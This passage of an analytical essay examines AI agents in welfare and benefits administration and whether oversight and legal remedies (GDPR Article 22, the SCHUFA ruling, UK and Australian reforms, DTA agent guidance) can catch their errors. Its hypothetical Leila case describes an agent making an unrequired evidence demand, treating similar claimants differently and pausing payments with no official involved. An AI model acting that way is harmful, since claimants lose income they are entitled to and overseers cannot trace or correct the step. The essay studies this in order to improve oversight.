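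Workload may matter as much as psychology. If an agent drafts 20,000 debt letters a month and a proper check takes ten minutes, the office needs about 3,300 hours of checking a month, or about 22 full-time staff at 150 hours each. If managers assign three people, each letter gets 81 seconds. The office can truthfully say that an official approved every letter, but the officials will rarely have opened the pay records.

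Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its form of human review is effective. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval. This would allow a harmful system to be stopped when the agency decides whether to buy the software, without relying on a tired reviewer to catch problems in individual files. Robodebt shows the weakness of this approach, because ministers approved the scheme on the basis of a misleading proposal.

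### Which government systems are agents

By late 2026, governments were using AI widely, but the best-known systems that affected people's entitlements were not agents in the sense used here. Services Australia is a useful case because it inherited Robodebt's responsibilities and describes its technology in some detail. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* counts more than 600 automated processes in October 2024, about 95 per cent of which followed fixed rules. Some complete a whole claim, while others finish it after an official has dealt with the parts that need judgement.

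One of Services Australia's tools repeats a procedure that people have set, so it has almost none of an agent's freedom to choose its method. It could easily be mistaken for an agent because it logs into applications, moves through the screens as a human operator would, and copies information from one system to another. The agency says it is experimenting with and expanding into language models and chatbots.

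In the United States, the closest well-known case is WISeR, a trial in Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled people. It began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules, often before the patient receives them, and the companies get a share of the money Medicare saves. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment doesn't qualify.

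WISeR affects what care people can receive, but its published design calls for AI-assisted review and does not require an agent. A company could use an agent to collect and read the medical records before a clinician decides. The payment terms are a greater concern than whether the system is called an agent, because the clinician reviews cases for a company that earns more when Medicare pays for less. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their employer's interests first in a similar conflict.

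British examples are further from automated refusal. The employment agent that the government was exploring for 2027 would give guidance, though bad advice could still harm someone who followed it. The Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to flag possible fraud in applications for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, but officials examine the flagged cases. This system is closer to the Dutch risk model than to an agent.

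| System | Stage | Effect on entitlements | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia's rules-based processes | In regular use | Direct | No |
| Services Australia's language-model tools | Mostly experimental | Mainly indirect, through information and help for staff | Not as described |
| Microsoft Copilot in Australia's disability scheme | Trial of a drafting tool | Possible, through the draft budget that a planner considers | No |
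| Medicare's WISeR | Trial with real patients | Direct | Not by design |
| Estonia's Bürokratt | In use, with an upgrade under way | Indirect, through answers to enquiries | Partly, once it can query databases |
| Britain's employment guidance | Planned experiment | Indirect | Yes, if built as planned |

This is a partial list of systems, and public descriptions can be out of date. Services Australia's figure of 600 processes was two years old by October 2026. Officials may also use general-purpose assistants without a formal project. Peterson cites early evidence that public employees often start using generative AI on their own initiative, before their organisations write guidance. A caseworker who lets an assistant summarise every file has already given up some judgement, even if the agency has not adopted an agent.

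### Oversight built for occasional approvals

Government departments also have people who can stop a project before it reaches the public. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* reports interviews with six German officials from federal, state and local agencies. They described separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, and said some of these units could veto a project. Relations between the units and project teams were often adversarial, and some teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the units.

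Such units may slow the adoption of agents more effectively than a reviewer can slow an agent already in use. They usually became involved when something changed, such as when a team started a project, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Oversight was generally not continuous after approval. That suits a program whose behavior stays the same, but an agent could start to misread a new form or find a shortcut through another agency's records without anyone changing the project.

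The study recommends that the departments using agents supervise them continuously, with some central control. This would add work for staff who, according to the interviews, often have heavy workloads and few digital skills. The study also describes the difficulties as intensified versions of existing problems, which supports the claim that agents mainly speed up existing harms. But the evidence is thin, because all six officials were recruited through a course on AI in the public sector that one of the researchers coordinated.

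Officials who want to object to an agent also have few independent test results to cite. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, with checks by experts, to analyse 1,304 papers about benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare AI systems. It looked for benchmarks that used realistic public-sector tasks forming part of a whole process, and that reported cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all the criteria. The largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in the range of results reported.

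Testing a whole process matters because a mistake can occur well before the final decision. An agent might score 95 per cent when researchers give it a complete file and ask whether the person qualifies, but do much worse when it has to find the documents itself. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that research on the Dutch and Michigan failures often criticises focusing too much on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it.

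Even with poor public benchmarks, an agency can use its own closed cases to test an AI agent. That could be a better test, because the files would be real and officials could check the agent's answers against later appeals. But the agency would have to look for mistakes that could get the project cancelled, and Australian officials showed little interest in doing that after Robodebt's trials.

So far, the evidence fits the prediction of slow diffusion for agents that decide entitlements, but it fits less well for AI in general. Medicare's WISeR affects medical care, yet it began about six months after it was announced, which suggests that a government can move quickly when it expects to save money. Caution is also not the only reason for the delay with agents. According to the German study, agents work best where a service is already digital from start to finish, while many agencies still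 combine old computer systems with manual steps. As agencies replace those systems, they will remove one obstacle to agents, whether or not their oversight has improved.

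## Whether legal remedies for automated decisions work for agents

If officials miss an agent's mistake, the person it harms has to rely on the law. Legal protections against automated decisions usually require the agency to tell people that software made a decision about them, give reasons, offer a way to challenge the decision, and take responsibility for the result. If the continuity thesis is right, these protections should work about as well on agents as on older software. They worked badly in the benefit scandals, so the test of the thesis is whether they would fail with agents for the same reasons or for a new one.

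### One benefits case over 38 days

Suppose Leila works irregular hours and receives a benefit that tops up her wages. Her benefits office uses an agent to confirm that claimants are still entitled to their money, and the agent reviews her claim:

- **Day 1:** The agent gathers tax and payroll records and finds a café that Leila has not mentioned recently.
- **Day 4:** It questions her in an online chat. She says she worked there for three weeks and the café has since closed.
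- **Day 9:** It asks for a letter from the café confirming when she left, and gives her 14 days. The law does not require this letter, and the agent accepted a final payslip from another claimant in the same position.
- **Day 24:** The letter has not arrived, so the agent pauses her payments.
- **Day 38:** It drafts a refusal because she did not supply evidence. An official sees that the letter is missing and approves the draft.

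| Step | A decision to give notice of? | Reasons to disclose? | Something to appeal? | Someone answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering records | Probably not | At most, a list of the records it opened | No | The office, for its use of her data |
| Questioning her | No | Perhaps none on record | No | The office in general, though no official chose the questions |
| Asking for the letter | Doubtful | The agent's own account, which may be wrong | Probably not, since her benefit has not changed yet | The office, though no official knew of the request |
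| Pausing payment | Yes, in effect | "Letter not received" | Yes, if the law counts a pause as a decision | The office, which let the agent pause payments |
| Refusing the claim | Yes | "Letter not received" | Yes | The official who approved it, and the office |

The protections apply most clearly on day 38, when little is left to decide. Leila's problem began on day 9, at a step that looks like preparation, and she lost her income on day 24. The stated reason is true, but it does not explain why she needed a letter when another claimant did not.

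A human caseworker could also have demanded a letter that Leila had no way to get, but Leila or a tribunal could have asked the caseworker why.

An appeal might still work well for Leila. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, writes that Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the body that heard Robodebt appeals, reconsiders the whole case and makes the decision again. The tribunal would not need to know why the agent asked for a letter. It could look at Leila's bank statements, see when the café stopped paying her, and restore her benefit. For claimants who reach the tribunal, an appeal works as well against an agent's decision as against one made by a formula.

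### What counts as a decision in Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally rely on the third exception, so Leila's protection would depend largely on the safeguards in the authorising law.

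In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. If the court had agreed, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

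By the same reasoning, Leila's case may still fall under Article 22 even though an official approved the decision on day 38. If officials accept nearly every draft, the agent's draft could be the real decision. But SCHUFA was about a score that one company gave another, and a court might treat an agent and an official in the same office differently. The pause on day 24 is simpler, because it stopped her income and no official took part. The request on day 9 is the hardest case, because it largely determined the result but didn't affect her benefit at the time.

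Carney says that neither EU nor Australian law currently treats an automated prediction of suspicion as a decision. He thinks people should not be able to appeal against such a prediction, because it is no different from a human investigator's choice of which files to examine first. His argument works when the software stops after flagging a file, but an agent might pick a person's file, then question them and pause their payments without first handing the case to an official.

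Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists four safeguards: organisations must tell people about the automated process, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention, and let them contest the result. Special conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

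The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition to a right of challenge, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A right of challenge protects only people who use it, and about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal.

The ICO's draft guidance also defines a decision very broadly. According to the law firm Wiggin, the definition covers any conclusion reached after analysis that may influence later actions or engage a person's rights. The agent's conclusion that it needed a letter seems to fit. But the safeguards apply only to significant decisions, and a request for a letter may not look significant until the claimant fails to supply one.

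The British safeguards also apply only where there is no meaningful human involvement, which gives an office a reason to call its official's check meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* found that organisations were inconsistent about this. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* cites earlier ICO guidance that the human involvement should come after the automated decision and relate to the actual outcome. The official on day 38 arguably meets both conditions without looking at the request that led to the refusal. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon expected the ICO to publish later in 2026, may clarify the test.

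The EU's AI Act depends less on finding a single decision. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must build such a system to record events and allow human oversight. Public bodies must assess its likely effect on people's rights before using it. They must also monitor how it runs, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties would cover all 38 days of Leila's case, although her right to an explanation would still depend on whether there was a decision.

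The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, the National Law Review reported that month. Offices may also be able to avoid these duties, because a system that only does preparatory work can fall outside the high-risk category if it does not profile people. An office might describe its agent as preparatory because an official signs the refusal, but that would be hard to defend if the agent can pause payments.

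### Australia's unfinished rules

In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of how the process worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

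More than three years later, this framework does not exist. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ended in January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the reform, which the government announced in July 2026. In November the department had still not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). This Vietnamese news report covers a warning from Australia's Centre for Public Integrity that Robodebt could happen again.

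Some narrower rules already apply. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts federal laws, and its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. The note does not settle whether an agent also needs authority to choose what evidence to demand.

According to another OPC guide, Senate committees will ask whether software would make discretionary judgements or apply fixed criteria too rigidly. Rigidity was a serious fault in older systems, but Leila had the opposite problem, because the agent treated two similar people differently.

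From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and many companies must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator expects the rule to cover most generative AI output used in such decisions, unless people supervise it extensively. The rule is therefore broad enough to cover many agents. But a privacy policy describes an agency's general practices, so it would not tell Leila that an agent had paused her payments or why.

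Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go further. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require openness about where government uses automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a parliament-tracking site, describes the bill as covering "significant automated administrative action". If this reflects the bill's wording, the bill might cover a pause or a demand for documents more easily than a law about decisions would. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in November.

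### Carney's stress test

Carney tests Australia's reforms by imagining two future welfare programs. One is the same as Robodebt except that it is legal, and the other uses a sophisticated machine learning system or a language model. He asks whether people would find out about the automation and could get their cases reviewed, whether a successful review would help others, and whether the government would correct the fault.

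People might learn that an agency was using automation, but not how it worked. Cabinet documents remain exempt from freedom of information requests, because the government rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic exemption. Agencies have to publish statements about their use of AI, but research that Carney cites found patchy compliance.

Review of individual decisions has improved since Robodebt. About 210 tribunal decisions went against the scheme at the first level, where hearings were private. The government appealed none of them, since an appeal would have led to a public ruling. The new tribunal can publish anonymised reasons for important first-level decisions, which makes it harder for a government to keep its losses private by not appealing.

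But claimants must still go through an internal review before they can reach the tribunal. The department allows itself 49 days for this and sometimes takes much longer. If Leila asked for a review on day 38 and the office took the full 49 days, she would get an answer on day 87, nine weeks after her payments stopped.

The tribunal can now also refer a systemic problem to the responsible department or minister, or to the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body. A department that receives a referral has three months to report what it has done, but nothing guarantees that it will meet the deadline or correct the fault. The first referral concerned the long-running apportionment error, and the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

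Governments have responded differently after a fault became public. Australian officials fairly quickly paused recovery of the debts affected by apportionment. But when British claimants with irregular earnings won similar rulings about Universal Credit, the government refused to change the scheme because rebuilding it would cost too much.

Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes but has done too little about errors that affect many people. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He also opposes giving weaker protection to systems that seem low-risk, because apportionment involved small sums each fortnight but did great damage overall.

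Most of these weaknesses would affect both a formula and a language model, which supports the continuity thesis. But two of the remedies would work less well on an agent. Carney wants the public to have unrestricted access to the algorithms agencies use. That would have exposed Robodebt's averaging, but reading an agent's instructions would not show that it was about to ask Leila for a letter. The tribunal, for its part, can refer a problem only after recognising it as systemic. A ruling against averaging applies to everyone with an averaged debt, but the problem with Leila's letter may look like an isolated case.

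### What Australia now asks of agencies that use agents

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on technology, published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard on 4 June 2026. The existing standard covers AI systems in general. The addendum gives best-practice guidance on what changes when a system plans its own work and acts through tools, including how agencies should:

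- decide who has authority over the agent and who is accountable for it
- limit what it remembers and for how long
- set clear decision points and approvals, and keep its planning within bounds
- control the tools it can use and the data it exchanges with other agents
- test how agents interact, as well as how each one performs
- monitor agents continuously, and be able to stop them and return to a safe state

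Several of these measures could have helped Leila. The office could have required an official's approval before any pause. Monitoring might have shown that the agent was demanding letters from some claimants and payslips from others, and a rollback could have restored her payments. But these measures are instructions to agencies, and the published summary of the guidance does not mention a new right for claimants to see the agent's log or challenge what it did.

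DTA warns that agents can introduce "new failure modes, control gaps, and oversight challenges", and that a lack of clear decision points can let errors cascade. Officials evidently think the earlier standard still applies but does not go far enough. They also advise agencies to build in decision points, which suggests they do not expect an agent's work to divide into clear decisions on its own. Officials still tell agencies to follow existing law, so the guidance is not evidence that they think the legal remedies have failed.

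The recommended form of oversight doesn't require a person to approve every case. DTA's example is a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed. The Royal Commission, by contrast, thought some human services decisions should ideally end with a human decision-maker. Under the British rules, a supervisor watching a thousand cases at once would probably not be meaningfully involved in Leila's case, so the four safeguards should apply to any significant decision in that case.

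DTA also calls for agents to produce auditable "reasoning logs". Rystrøm and colleagues caution that a language model's explanation may not reflect the real basis of its output. A record of the agent's actions would be stronger evidence in an appeal. It could show that the agent accepted a payslip from one claimant but required a letter from another, whatever explanation it gave.

### From single decisions to continuing processes

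Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents change what oversight has to examine. Their typology has five classes of system:

- **Hand-coded** systems follow rules that people wrote.
- **Glass-box** systems learn rules from data that experts can still inspect.
- **Black-box** systems learn rules that even experts cannot usefully inspect.
- **General-purpose** systems, such as language models, come from broad training that an outside company has usually done.
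- **Agentic** systems take a series of actions over time.

With the first four, an auditor can check whether an output, such as a score or a refusal, was right. With an agent, Rystrøm and colleagues think that the auditor should check whether the whole process had suitable limits, and that someone should be able to intervene while it runs. They argue that responsibility shifts from separate decisions to a continuing process, which makes it harder to attribute an outcome to a particular person.

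This fits Leila's case well, but some of the difficulty comes from earlier classes in the typology. Black-box systems had already made reasons for decisions harder to give, and general-purpose models had divided responsibility between the agency and the company that trained the model. Agents add the sequence of actions. The argument is also conceptual, so it does not show how often people lose the ability to challenge a result because an agent produced it.

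Long before AI agents, it could be unclear what counted as a decision. In 1990 Australia's High Court held that a reviewable decision generally has to be final, or at least operative and determinative. During Robodebt, officials exploited this by refusing or delaying the final decision that would have given people access to outside review, so recipients had to keep arguing with the department or give up.

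Australia also has an old statistical tool that sorts jobseekers into levels of employment support. The result affects what they must do to keep their benefit, but they cannot appeal it because it does not count as final. In May 2026 the government said it would replace the tool. Carney also cites research on Universal Credit which found that decisions depend on long chains of data from employers and the tax office. The officials who answer questions may therefore know little about how a decision was made.

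Remedies have also failed in cases where it was clear what the decision was. Australia uses an algorithm to set the level of home care that older people receive. According to Chaney, staff could not override its results for most of a year, even when they were wrong. The government eventually allowed corrections, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect". A better legal definition of a decision would not have helped in this case. Cost, delay, poor notice and officials' resistance to correction explain most of the known failures, and all of them could affect remedies for agents' decisions too.

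Agents do make it harder to define which steps count as reviewable decisions. Lawmakers could have listed the jobseeker tool's sorting as one, because it happens at a known step, but they cannot list in advance the steps of an agent that asks one person for a letter and another for a payslip. They could instead define reviewable decisions by their effect, so that people could challenge any pause in payment and any demand that could lead to someone losing their benefit. Leila could then object on day 9, while she still had an income. The SCHUFA judgment and the ICO's draft definition both go partway towards this approach.

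This would create more appeals, and a surge could overwhelm the people who hear them. Carney warns that few steps before a final decision do enough harm to justify a separate appeal. An office could avoid many of these disputes by not letting the agent pause payments.

Correcting the same kind of mistake for other claimants would be harder than cancelling Robodebt's averaged debts. To find other people in Leila's position, the office would have to search the agent's logs for unreasonable demands, which might be for a letter in one case and an old tenancy agreement in another. Someone would have to monitor the agent's behaviour across many claims, as Rystrøm and colleagues recommend. Carney's regulator could do this, although he proposed it because of failures in much simpler software.
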